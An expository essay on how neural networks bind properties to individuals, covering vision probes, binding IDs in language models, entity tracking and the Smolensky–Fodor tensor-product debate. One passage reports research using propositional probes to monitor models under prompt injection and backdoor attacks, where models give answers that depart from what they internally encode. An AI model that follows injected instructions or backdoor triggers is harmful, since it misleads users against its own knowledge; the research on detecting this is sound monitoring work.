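The argument does not distinguish the network's marker from the probe's answer. A probe trained on ordinary photographs learns to use every helpful clue, including distance and class. Suppose the network had an imperfect identity marker that favoured "same" by odds of 4 to 1 at any distance. If 80% of nearby pairs belong to the same object, the combined odds for a nearby pair are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If only 20% of distant pairs do, the combined odds for a distant pair are even, or 50%. The probe's estimate would therefore fall with distance even though the marker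 was equally reliable at every distance.

*I Walk the Line* provides a better test because its two blobs are identical, so the probe can't use class or appearance to tell them apart. Tartaglini and Lepori also tested the probe on images in which they rotated or rearranged the patches, which broke up the blobs' continuous outlines. Accuracy for DINOv2 fell from 98.7% to 87.2%. A continuous outline therefore contributes to the signal, but most of the signal remains without one. Because the blobs look the same, much of what remains probably comes from how close the patches are to each other.

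*Objects as Addresses* (2026) controls for both class and distance. It compares pairs of patches on one object with pairs on two objects of the same category in the same photograph, and includes equal numbers of both at every distance and direction. This matching lowers the AUC from closeness alone on COCO from 0.79 to 0.5, which is chance. The unmatched figure is not far below the 0.83 to 0.87 that Geusen and Konukoglu report for pretrained models on ADE20K.

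The researchers trained no probe. They measured how similar two patches' vectors were and got AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models. They then examined attention heads, the independent sets of queries, keys and values that each layer computes. They used 102 photographs to choose the best head in each model and tested it on other photographs. Comparing where patches attend, or their queries or keys, gave AUCs of 0.62 to 0.81, with MAE scoring highest.

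In these attention heads, patches of one object tend to attend to the same region of the image. *Objects as Addresses* calls the average position of a patch's attention its attention address. Using 215 photographs that each showed several people, the researchers tried to predict whether two body parts, such as a head and a torso, belonged to the same person. Addresses from one DINOv2 attention head gave an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the similarity of the patches' vectors. A person's head and torso look quite different, so similar appearance can't explain the result.

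The researchers also pasted two identical zebras onto the same background. In all nine combinations of zebra and background, the copies had separate addresses. Moving one copy shifted its address by 4.7 patches on average and the other copy's by 1.0. These heads were at layer 10 of 12, so some heads can separate exact copies even late in a network, though Li and colleagues' probe confused copies of this kind.

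Closeness and class probably explain much of what the trained probes detect, especially on small objects, but not all of it, because these heads still distinguish individuals after the researchers have ruled out both. The heads provide a location that an object's patches share. Two people embracing would be hard to distinguish, since their locations might be nearly the same.

### From pairs to individuals

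Even a reliable answer for each pair would not amount to an object token. If three patches *x*, *y* and *z* are marked by tokens, and *x* has the same token as *y*, and *y* the same as *z*, then *x* must have the same token as *z*. Mathematicians call a relation with this property transitive. A probe's answers for pairs need not be. Take a quadratic probe that multiplies matching entries, adds the products and subtracts 0.5:

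| Pair | Vectors | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | same |
| *y* and *z* | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | same |
| *x* and *z* | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −0.5 | different |

These answers don't divide the patches into objects. Singal's results suggest that real probes behave this way on large objects, linking each part of a bus to its neighbours but often not linking its front to its back.

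Treating patches as one object whenever a chain of links connects them could fix this, but then a single false link between two objects would merge them. Two mugs of thirty patches each have 900 pairs with one patch on each mug. If the probe wrongly links just 1% of those pairs, we would expect nine false links. A probe can therefore classify 90% of pairs correctly and still divide an image into objects very poorly.

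Clustering methods, which group patches by their overall pattern of similarity, are less fragile. Geusen and Konukoglu scored how well such groups match the true objects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. DINOv2 scored 0.273 and DINOv3 0.354, although both had done well on pairs. Training on object outlines raised the score of the researchers' own, much smaller-scale model to 0.423.

Li and colleagues' identity probe seems to be a more direct test for tokens, because it assigns every patch to a numbered object, which makes its answers close to transitive. It did worse than comparing pairs of patches. They say this is because sorting patches into a few numbered objects discards information in the vectors. The probe also uses the same weights for every photograph, so "object 3" has to correspond to the same part of the vector space each time. Suppose a network marks each object with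 a direction on a circle, and two objects in a photograph get 10° and 30°. A probe that divides the circle into ten fixed sectors of 36° puts both objects in the first sector, though comparing their directions could tell them apart. The identity probe's weaker result therefore counts against a fixed set of labels that the network reuses in every picture, but it doesn't settle whether the network creates new labels for each picture.

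Attention addresses are a candidate for such labels. The researchers found that five numbers calculated from a patch's query predict much of where its attention lands. Clustering patches by these numbers scored 0.615 on 1,587 COCO photographs, compared with 0.289 for DINOv2's final vectors and 0.356 for SPOT, a model that builds slots. The score counts only patches on objects, so it doesn't penalize the method for breaking the background into fragments.

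Treated as tokens, addresses would pass the duplicates test but fail the persistence test, as other location-based codes do. *Objects as Addresses* also includes an intervention on the same 215 photographs that is relevant to the access test. The researchers changed the query of a patch on person A so that its five numbers matched those of a patch on person B. They measured the share of the edited patch's attention that went to B minus the share that went to A. At the edited head, this difference rose from −0.50 to 0.22. Equally large random changes that preserved the five numbers left it at −0.49, so the numbers do control where this head attends.

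At two later heads that also distinguish individuals, the difference rose only from −0.36 to −0.25 and from −0.28 to −0.24, so both still favoured person A. If the whole network relied on an object token, the edit should have had a larger effect at these heads. However, the edit affected only one patch at one head, and the later heads could still use the rest of that patch's vector and all the other patches of person A.

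## How do language models keep track of which individual has which property?

A language model has to group words much as a vision model has to group patches. Given the text "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?", it has to connect "Ann" with "pie", not "jam". The model can't have learned this pairing in training, because this Pete and Ann exist only in this text. The pairing must therefore be in the activation vectors that the model computes for the text.

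### Early probes of changing facts

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tested whether two early transformer language models, BART and T5, keep track of facts as a text changes them. One set of texts listed the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. The researchers trained the models further on such texts, froze them, and averaged the vectors of the words that first described a beaker, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". They then used a probe to predict from this average which statements about the beaker were true after the last instruction. The average can reflect the instructions because a word's vector in these models can depend on later words as well as earlier ones.

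The probes got every fact right for about 75% of beakers, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing had changed and 65% for probes on a network with random weights. They got every beaker right in only 8% of texts for BART and 14% for T5. The probes did better on a text adventure game, getting about 95 to 97% of objects and pairs of objects right, compared with 82% for a baseline without a language model. When Li, Nye and Andreas edited the vectors, the text the models generated changed in predictable ways.

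*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) disputes this view. Its tests used the models' predictions instead of probes, and suggested that such models either do not capture the state of the world or do not use it. The probing results also do not show how a model connects a beaker with its contents, because the researchers had already specified which words described which beaker.

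### A label shared by Ann and pie

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed an answer. On their account, the model gives Pete and jam one label and Ann and pie another. To answer the question, it looks for the food with the same label as Ann. They call these labels binding IDs, and they propose that each one is a vector that the model adds to the vector for the word's content:

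vector at "Ann" = *f*(Ann) + *b*(2)

vector at "pie" = *g*(pie) + *c*(2)

Here *f*(Ann) and *g*(pie) represent the person and the food, and *b*(2) and *c*(2) are the halves of the second binding ID, one for people and one for foods. The halves can be different vectors as long as later layers can match them. Neither half depends on the word it goes with, so if Ann loved tea, the vector at "tea" would be *g*(tea) + *c*(2).

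The activation vector contains only the sum, so we can't observe *c*(2) directly, but we can estimate the difference between two IDs. We take many texts with different foods, average the vectors of the foods in the second pair, and subtract the average for the foods in the first pair. If each food is equally likely to appear in either pair, the foods' own contributions cancel, leaving *c*(2) − *c*(1). Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples for this.

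Suppose that a toy model's vectors have two entries:

| Food | Vector in the first pair | Vector in the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| jam | (5, 1) | (6, 4) |
| pie | (2, 3) | (3, 6) |

The averages are (3.5, 2) and (4.5, 5), so the difference between the IDs is (1, 3). In our text, jam is in the first pair and pie is in the second. Adding (1, 3) to jam's vector gives (6, 4), and subtracting it from pie's gives (2, 3). These are the vectors the two foods would have if Pete loved pie and Ann loved jam. If the model relies on binding IDs, it should now answer that Ann loves jam, although the text has not changed.

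### Swapping the labels

Feng and Steinhardt made this swap in Meta's LLaMA-30B. In each text, two people were in the capitals of different countries, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and a question asked for the name of one person's city. They scored only whether the model chose that person's city over the other person's, so an accuracy near zero means it nearly always chose the other person's.

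| Change to the vectors | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the IDs of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the IDs of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The double swap is a good check because it gives each person and country the other pair's ID, so each person matches the right country again and the right answers return. The text never mentioned Paris or Bangkok, so the edits affected reasoning as well as copying. In a harder version for a larger model, the question listed which colour the residents of several cities like and asked which colour one of the people likes. Swapping the IDs on one side lowered accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%.

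The IDs are reusable, so the same ones can mark a person and a country or a colour and a shape. In texts about capitals with three pairs each, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between the IDs with differences estimated from other kinds of text. Accuracy was 80% with differences from texts about who likes which food and 71% with differences from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with differences from texts about capitals and 33% for guessing.

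They also found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where a model stored the pairing of an option and its letter directly in the option's vector, without a separate label.

### Reading out whole facts

If words that belong together share a label, a probe can use the labels to reconstruct facts. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces a method that does this in two steps. Probes first identify the content of each word's vector, such as a name or an occupation. The method then compares the vectors along a small set of directions, called the binding subspace, where the vectors of words that belong together are similar. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", it produces WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). For our text, it would ideally produce Loves(Pete, jam) and Loves(Ann, pie).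 The probes, trained on simple template sentences, also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish.

Feng and colleagues then studied three situations in which a model's answers depart from the text. In a prompt injection, the input includes an instruction meant to mislead the model. In a backdoor attack, someone has trained the model to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. In the third, gender bias leads the model to give a stereotyped answer. The decoded facts still agreed with the text in all three. They conclude that language models often encode a faithful model of the world but give answers that don't reflect it.

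The result shows that the correct pairing was available in the vectors. It doesn't show that the model represented only that pairing, because something else in the model produced the wrong answer, and the probes did not measure it. If a model answers "jam" while the probes decode Loves(Ann, pie), the decoded fact did not determine that answer. Propositional probes would be most useful for catching misleading answers in cases like this, where the network had information that it did not use to answer.

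### First person, second person

Later papers examine what distinguishes one binding ID from another. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) reports that a small set of directions in the activation vectors mainly encodes order and causally determines which words the model pairs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes similar labels, called ordering IDs, for the characters, objects and states in a story. These labels mark each item as the first or second of its type, regardless of which word names it. In our text, Ann would be the second person and pie the second food.

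The same work explains how a model could use such labels. It compares the process to following a pointer in a computer program:

1. The model creates a label, such as "second", when the pair appears in the text.
2. The vector at "pie" holds a copy of this label as an address, next to the information that the word is "pie".
3. When the question mentions Ann, the model brings another copy of the label to the last word of the text, as a pointer.
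4. An attention head compares the pointer with the addresses, finds the match at "pie", and copies the food from there.

Feng and Steinhardt had already tested whether the model relies only on word positions. The models they studied add position information during attention, so the researchers could change a vector's apparent position in the text without changing the vector itself. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people had almost no effect on the answers, so the label stays with the vector when the vector moves. But the model may still have used position to assign the label in the first place, since a label that means "second" could come from the order of the clauses.

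### Why position fails in a long list

Our example about Pete and Ann comes from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025). They argue that using short lists led earlier studies to overstate the role of order, and they describe two other ways a model could find the answer. In the lexical mechanism, the model finds the food that goes with the name "Ann". In the reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already located.

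To tell the mechanisms apart, they ran a model on pairs of texts such as these:

- Text 1 pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves.
- Text 2 pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.

They copied the vector at the last word of text 2 into the model's run on text 1, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The model's answer then depends on what the copied vector contains.

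| What the copied vector contains | Answer in text 1 |
|---|---|
| Position ("the second pair") | jam |
| Name ("Ann") | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

With 20 groups of words, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers there came from groups close to the right one, as if the model represented position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for this imprecision.

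The mix also depends on the question. For "What does Ann love?", the model relies mainly on the name. This can't work for "Who loves pie?", because these models process text from left to right. The vector at "Ann" is complete before "pie" appears, so it can't contain the information that Ann goes with pie. The model has to find "Ann" another way and point to it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector held a pointer or just the answer itself by giving text 2 an answer, "cod", that did not appear in text 1. Copying the vector no longer made the model give the answer from text 2, as we would expect if the vector held a pointer to a word that wasn't in text 1. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model did answer "cod".

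They combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score *Y* of each group *i* in the list:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*₁*N*(*i*) + *w*₂[*i* = *l*] + *w*₃[*i* = *r*]

*N* is a bell curve centred on the position in the copied vector, and wider for positions in the middle of the list. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. *l* is the group with the right name, and *r* is the group that the pointer indicates. The weights *w*₂ and *w*₃ also vary with the group's position. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against those of a small Gemma model. A rule based on exact position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50).

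The three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. But every name and food in the experiment was different. When each name belongs to only one person, a lexical mechanism can work perfectly without telling individuals apart.

### Order and name in attention

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) locates the order and name signals inside individual attention heads. The model read a text describing nine objects in nine boxes and had to say which box held a given object. A head finds the right box by matching the query at the last word with the boxes' keys.

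To isolate the order signal, the researchers multiplied every entry of the query by every entry of the key and averaged these products over many texts. They did this separately for boxes whose place in the list matched the object's place and for boxes whose place did not:

Δ*C* = average of *qk*ᵀ for matching boxes − average of *qk*ᵀ for other boxes

The difference Δ*C* mainly keeps the interactions that depend on matching order. Changing which object the question asked about isolated the name signal in a similar way. In the heads studied, order took up two or three dimensions, and the object's name took up nine or ten.

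They then took two boxes and swapped the order parts of their keys, the name parts, or both. Swapping one part moved some of the head's attention from the correct box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random sets of directions of the same size had almost no effect. Some attention stayed with the original box even after both swaps, so these heads probably use other information too.

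The network therefore uses order and name as separate signals, and both are linear in the sense that each occupies a small set of directions. The head uses them to compute a match between two vectors, which requires multiplication, as in the quadratic probes for pairs of image patches.

### Training networks from scratch

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which makes it hard to know why they develop these mechanisms. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on artificial sequences. In one task, the input had the form "Pete jam Ann pie Ann" and the network had to output "pie". The actual inputs used arbitrary symbols, paired differently each time, so the network couldn't memorise the answers.

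Li and Webb changed the vector at the final word, which serves as the question. They subtracted the average vector for questions about the first pair and added the average for questions about the second, or the reverse. The transformer then gave the other individual's property every time. So did a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without attention that receives the whole sequence as one long vector. They conclude that such mechanisms can develop without attention.

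This is weaker evidence of binding IDs than Feng and Steinhardt's swaps, because the edit changed only the question. The pairs were always in the same positions, so a network would pass this test if it represented "the question is about the first pair", then looked up the second or fourth word. Li and Webb analysed the transformer's attention heads in more detail and found some that carry the pair's label regardless of the words. They say it is still an open question how the network without attention implements its solution.

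The diversity of the training data mattered more than the design. Li and Webb showed this most fully with a second task, in which the network had to continue a pattern. After "jam pie jam, tea ale", the correct next word is "tea", and after "jam pie pie, tea ale" it is "ale". They call the first word of each group A and the second B, so the patterns are ABA and ABB. At the third word, they replaced the average vector for one pattern with the average for the other and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer.

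One experiment varied how many words appeared in only one role during training, either always as A or always as B. When every word had a fixed role, a network could learn which words were A and which were B without representing the roles separately. Accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind stayed near its maximum however many words had fixed roles, but the share of successful swaps fell from 98% when none did to nearly zero when all did. Networks that perform equally well can therefore differ in what they represent.

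The comparison is less direct because the accuracy near the maximum and the failed swaps come from different examples. Li and Webb measured the swaps on examples in which the words' usual roles were reversed, and networks trained with a small vocabulary and a strong bias also answered such examples less accurately. In another of their experiments, which avoids this problem, a network trained with an unbiased vocabulary of 100 words could be right at least 95% of the time when only 5% of swaps worked. With much longer training, the rate of successful swaps rose sharply. With 500 or more words, it was close to 100% from the start.

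Bias had a smaller effect on the task with names and properties, where successful swaps fell from 100% to 44%. In real text, names and foods also have mostly fixed roles, so we can't assume that a model uses binding IDs just because it answers correctly about Ann.

### Does the label belong to Ann or to her place in the text?

A binding ID has several properties of an object token. It is arbitrary, since nothing about Ann determines her label, and the model can reuse it for another individual in another text. It connects Ann to a fact the model has just encountered, and later layers use it to retrieve that fact, as the access test requires. But if Ann's label only means "second pair", it marks a place in the text, much as an attention address marks a place in a picture.

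We could tell these two possibilities apart by continuing the text: "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Ann hates tea, Pete hates ale." The vector at "ale" should have Pete's label, "first", if labels belong to individuals, and the label "fourth" if they number the clauses.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, come close to this test. They used longer texts with several facts about each person and could linearly decode two numbers from the vector of each property. The first is the person's place in the order of introduction, and the second is the relation's. If Pete loves jam and hates ale while Ann loves pie and hates tea, then pie is at (2, 1) and tea is at (2, 2). The properties form a rough grid when plotted along the two main directions.

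The model uses this grid. When Dai and colleagues shifted the vector for the person in the question by one step along the person direction, the model became less likely to give that person's property and more likely to give the next person's. Large changes along the grid's directions lowered accuracy, while equally large changes along random directions had little effect.

They then shuffled the facts about the second and third person but left the first person's facts in their original order. In our example, the fact that Ann hates tea would come before the fact that she loves pie. A probe trained on the shuffled texts still predicted the numbers in the original texts well, and vice versa, with an *R*² of about 0.8. The number for "loves" therefore seems to depend on when the text first introduced that relation, not just on where the word "pie" is.

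This is good evidence that relations keep their numbers. It is weaker evidence about people, because in Dai and colleagues' examples, all the facts about one person appear together and the people appear in the same order. A label for Ann would therefore match a label for the passage about Ann. Some of the texts use pronouns, such as "Bob currently works as a coach" followed by "he hates being a guard", but the model doesn't have to choose between two people to interpret "he" because Bob is the person under discussion. The researchers say they did not study how a model decides which entities get numbers, or what happens when an entity's role changes.

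### Two people called Carol

A more direct version of the duplicates test uses repeated names. Feng and Steinhardt included texts such as "Carol from Italy likes arts. Carol from Japan likes hunting", and asked what Carol from Italy likes. The model always answered correctly. When the researchers swapped the IDs of the countries or of the hobbies, it always gave the other Carol's hobby.

So the name alone can't have determined which hobby the model chose. But the experiment edited the vectors at the countries and hobbies, not at the word "Carol". The result would be the same if the model linked Italy with arts and Japan with hunting and had no representation of either woman. A question about one of the Carols also has to distinguish her from the other, and here it does so by country. A stronger test could introduce two people called Ann, add a new fact about one of them in a later sentence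 that calls her "she", and then ask for that fact, identifying her by something the text said about her earlier.

### When the facts change

An object token should also let a model replace an old fact with a new one. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, using texts that describe what is in seven boxes and how objects are then added, removed or moved. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 1 contains the", for the model to complete.

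If the model kept a running record, its vectors at the end of the text should show where every object is. In Code Llama 13B, linear probes at the last word located the mentioned objects with less than 30% accuracy, compared with about 12% by chance. But probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were nearly 90% accurate, compared with 50% by chance. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts only once the question is clear. A linear probe's failure can't rule out a record in some other format, but Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model works through the changes in the objects' locations one after another across its layers.

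This differs from what Li, Nye and Andreas found, perhaps because the models process text differently. In BART and T5, the vector at a beaker's first description can reflect everything that happens later. Code Llama processes text from left to right, so its vector at the first mention of a box can't reflect a later change.

Adding an object to a box works much like the binding described above. When an object is removed, the model instead marks the object's word with a tag that makes the object less likely to appear in the answer. Probes could detect this tag at both the object's word and the box's number, more accurately at the number. But when Tang and colleagues erased the tag, the object returned to the answer only if they erased it at the object's word.

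A tag on the word for an object applies to every box, as if "Pete no longer loves pie" could stop a model from answering that Ann loves pie. This flaw doesn't show up in the standard texts because they never contain two objects of the same kind, so the researchers wrote new texts that do and counted how often the model wrongly left an object out.

| Change in the text | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
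|---|---|---|
| Remove an object from a box that never held it | 84% | 49% |
| Remove one of two objects with the same name | 56% | 27% |
| Remove an object, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

In the second test, boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text describes removing the one in box 0. A model with a token for each pill would remove one and keep the other. Code Llama usually left out both. Erasing the tag restored the missing pill in about three quarters of the failures for each model, which is good evidence that the tag was the main cause.

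Llama 3.1, the larger model, almost always correctly handled the object that moved to another box, so it can let a later fact override an earlier one. But it still lost track of the remaining pill in about a quarter of cases. Tang and colleagues see signs that models also have a mechanism for removing an object from a particular box, but say it is too weak to overcome the tag on the word.

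## Is an individual part of the vector, or only recoverable from it?

Long before researchers found binding IDs in language models, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a binding scheme based on multiplication. His proposal started a dispute over whether a vector can have parts or whether we can only recover them from it.

The dispute began in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked neural networks as models of the mind. According to the summary in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996), they argued that thought is systematic, meaning that creatures that can think "Jack loves Jill" can generally also think "Jill loves Jack". This is easy to explain if thoughts consist of symbols, because both thoughts use the same symbols in a different arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network either fails to explain systematicity or succeeds only by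 implementing a system of symbols, as one computer language can implement another. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) was partly a response to this attack.

### Multiplying fillers and roles

In "cats chase dogs", the words are fillers, and the positions they occupy, such as subject and object, are roles. Smolensky gives each filler and each role its own vector. To record that a filler has a role, he multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The resulting grid of numbers is the tensor product of the two vectors. He then adds up the grids for all the filler-role pairs.

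Let cats be (2, 1), dogs (1, 3), subject (1, 1) and object (1, −1), with the verb left out for simplicity.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Dogs as object | (1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| Sum, "cats chase dogs" | (3, 1) | (4, −2) |

Written as one list, the sum is the vector (3, 1, 4, −2). To find who is chasing, we multiply each row by (½, ½), entry by entry, and add the products. The first row gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the second gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer is (2, 1), the vector for cats. Multiplying by (½, −½) instead gives (1, 3), the vector for dogs.

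This step is called unbinding. It works because (½, ½) gives 1 when multiplied with the subject role and 0 when multiplied with the object role, so whatever is in the object role cancels out. In general, if *f*ᵢ are the fillers, *r*ᵢ their roles and *u*ⱼ the unbinding vector for role *j*, then

(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) *u*ⱼ = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) = *f*ⱼ

Exact unbinding vectors exist if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires the role vectors to have at least as many entries as there are roles. If they are shorter, the other fillers don't cancel completely.

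"Dogs chase cats" has the rows (3, −1) and (4, 2). Its first column, (3, 4), is the same as before because it is the sum of the two animals' vectors, which doesn't depend on which animal does the chasing. The second column is the subject's vector minus the object's, so its signs reverse when the animals swap roles.

The form in the earlier sections also records a total and a difference for the two sisters. If the fillers are the ages 17 and 13 and the roles are (1, 1) for the elder sister and (1, −1) for the younger, the tensor product representation is (30, 4). Whether the elder sister is part of the form is a small version of the question philosophers later argued about.

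### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

Fodor and McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990) that Smolensky's solution doesn't work. They start from the fact that, with ordinary symbols, nobody can write "Jack loves Jill" without also writing "Jack". By their definition, one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede, *Language of Thought*), where tokening an expression means producing an actual instance of it.

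By this definition, the vector for cats, (2, 1), is not a constituent of (3, 1, 4, −2), because that pair appears nowhere in the list. Every entry depends on both animals. Fodor and McLaughlin infer that the vector can at most represent a structure, without having one. On their view, the absent parts can't cause anything, because a process can respond only to what is there, so a network that uses such vectors can't be sensitive to that structure. They write that classical constituents "can't be just imaginary" (quoted in Hadley 1996, *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*).

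Fodor and McLaughlin's second complaint is that Smolensky doesn't explain systematicity. They grant that he could wire a network so that it can represent "*a* loves *b*" if and only if it can represent "*b* loves *a*". But he could equally wire one so that the ability to represent "*a* loves *b*" came with the ability to represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. Systematicity would then be an accident of the wiring, whereas they take it to be a law of nature.

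The philosopher Tim van Gelder's 1990 distinction between concatenative and functional compositionality makes the first complaint more precise. In concatenative compositionality, a whole literally contains its parts, as a sentence contains words. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for making the whole from the parts and for getting the parts back. Smolensky's vectors are functionally compositional but usually not concatenatively so. Van Gelder considered functional compositionality a real alternative to Fodor's picture, while Aydede argues that the difference concerns only how a system implements its symbols. On Aydede's view, a system has a language of thought if its representations have a combinatorial syntax and its processes respond to that syntax, however it stores the parts.

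### Are the parts really missing?

The parts are missing from (3, 1, 4, −2), but that depends on the choice of role vectors. With (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, the same sentence has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The first column is now the vector for cats and the second is the vector for dogs, so each word has its own slot. Smolensky points out that such localised schemes are special cases of the tensor product. One example is NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English and had a separate group of input units for each of seven letters.

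We can turn the mixed version into the slotted one by taking half the sum and half the difference of its columns. A layer that begins with weighted sums can build this conversion into its weights and so compute the same results from either version. It would be strange if the animals could cause those results in only one of the versions. The choice of version would matter more if the network applied an operation directly to the entries, such as setting negative numbers to zero.

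The causal claim has a similar weakness. A unit with the weights (½, ½, −½, −½) has a total of 1.5 + 0.5 − 2 + 1 = 1 for "cats chase dogs" and −2 for "dogs chase cats". The unit is active only when the subject is cats, even though the vector (2, 1) never appears in the network.

Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, objects to van Gelder's account by comparing its symbols to abbreviations that save storage space. To draw inferences from an abbreviation, a system must first expand it, and the expanded form has ordinary parts. A system that skipped this step would need separate knowledge about every case and could never apply a general rule.

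The tensor product is a counterexample to the last point. Reversing the signs in the second column turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats", and the same operation swaps subject and object for any two animals, including ones the system has never encountered together. This rule is general and depends on structure, yet the system can apply it without recovering either animal. Hadley cites several networks from the early 1990s that performed general operations on whole vectors. Lormand may still be right about inferences that involve many steps or comparisons between parts, which no single weighted sum can perform.

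### Smolensky's answer and Guarini's

Smolensky's own answer was that a description in terms of symbols is only approximate. The rules for symbols predict exactly what happens next in a classical computer, but in the kind of network Smolensky had in mind, only the equations for individual units do. Guarini calls this a split-level architecture and stresses that the imprecision at the level of symbols would remain even if every unit worked perfectly.

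Smolensky replied to the second complaint that the classical theory gets systematicity "by assuming it", since the ability to rearrange symbols is part of what defines a symbol system. Hadley thinks this is unfair, because classical theorists do mention the algorithms that would produce systematicity, if only in outline. But Hadley then gives a better version of the reply. Symbols do nothing without a mechanism to process them, so if classical theorists may assume a suitable mechanism, Smolensky may assume one too.

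Guarini accepts that the parts are not tokened and uses this against Fodor and McLaughlin. A tensor product network can answer questions about who loves whom, so it is sensitive to structure. If it does so without classical constituents, it can't merely be implementing a classical system. Guarini also argues that such a network must be systematic. It can represent Jill loving Jack using only vectors for Jack, Jill and loving, and a procedure that multiplies any filler by any role.

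Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition. The vector in our example could equally be (3, 4) in the role (1, 0) plus (1, −2) in the role (0, 1). Guarini replied that one could also cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". How a system processes a sentence determines which division is right, and the same is true of vectors.

These replies work for a network that someone has designed to multiply fillers by roles. They establish much less about a network that learned its own vectors, because nobody has specified its fillers, its roles or its way of combining them. Smolensky wrote in 1990 that if networks ever learned to represent language by themselves, somebody would still have to explain how they did it. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, argued that Smolensky's solution still didn't work.

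### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a team that includes Smolensky, tested whether ordinary trained networks use tensor products without anyone having built them in. They first choose a set of fillers and roles. They then fit the equation

*h* = *W*(Σᵢ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

so that its vectors are as close as possible to the network's own. The table of weights *W* and the constant vector *b* allow for stretching, rotating and shifting. Finally, they put the equation's vector in place of the original one and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output.

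Unlike a probe, which can succeed using only a small part of a vector, the equation here has to replace the whole vector.

Their simplest networks reversed lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. When each letter's role gave its position from both ends of the list, the substituted vectors produced the correct reversed list at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of the network. Across four network designs and three tasks, average accuracy with these roles was never below 97.3%. The method failed on list reversal when all letters shared one role, which records the letters but not their order.

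This equation is fairly rigid, so it couldn't fit just any set of vectors. If roles are positions from the left, for instance, the vector for Q M Z minus the vector for Q S plus the vector for V S must equal the vector for V M Z. Having more roles didn't guarantee a better fit either. The 729 roles based on a letter's two neighbours did worse than the 21 based on its position from both ends. And when networks learned to put letters in alphabetical order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter, a single role for all letters was enough.

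The researchers then studied seven language models with up to 27 billion weights, using the vector at the full stop after a list or sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the text from this vector. It reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly from either the models' own vectors or the equation's vectors. On more complicated sentences, it did better with the equation's vectors. At the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from the equation's.

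McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has the symbolic structure in a noisy form and that the equation removes the noise. That is plausible, but the equation always receives the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the model's own vector has partly lost.

In the main test, the researchers replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS while it answered problems from six tasks, which covered arithmetic, logic, short Python programs and rewriting sentences. They replaced the vectors for each problem at every layer and left alone only those for the instructions and other fixed text. On all six tasks, the model's accuracy was close to its accuracy without the replacements. The largest average gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

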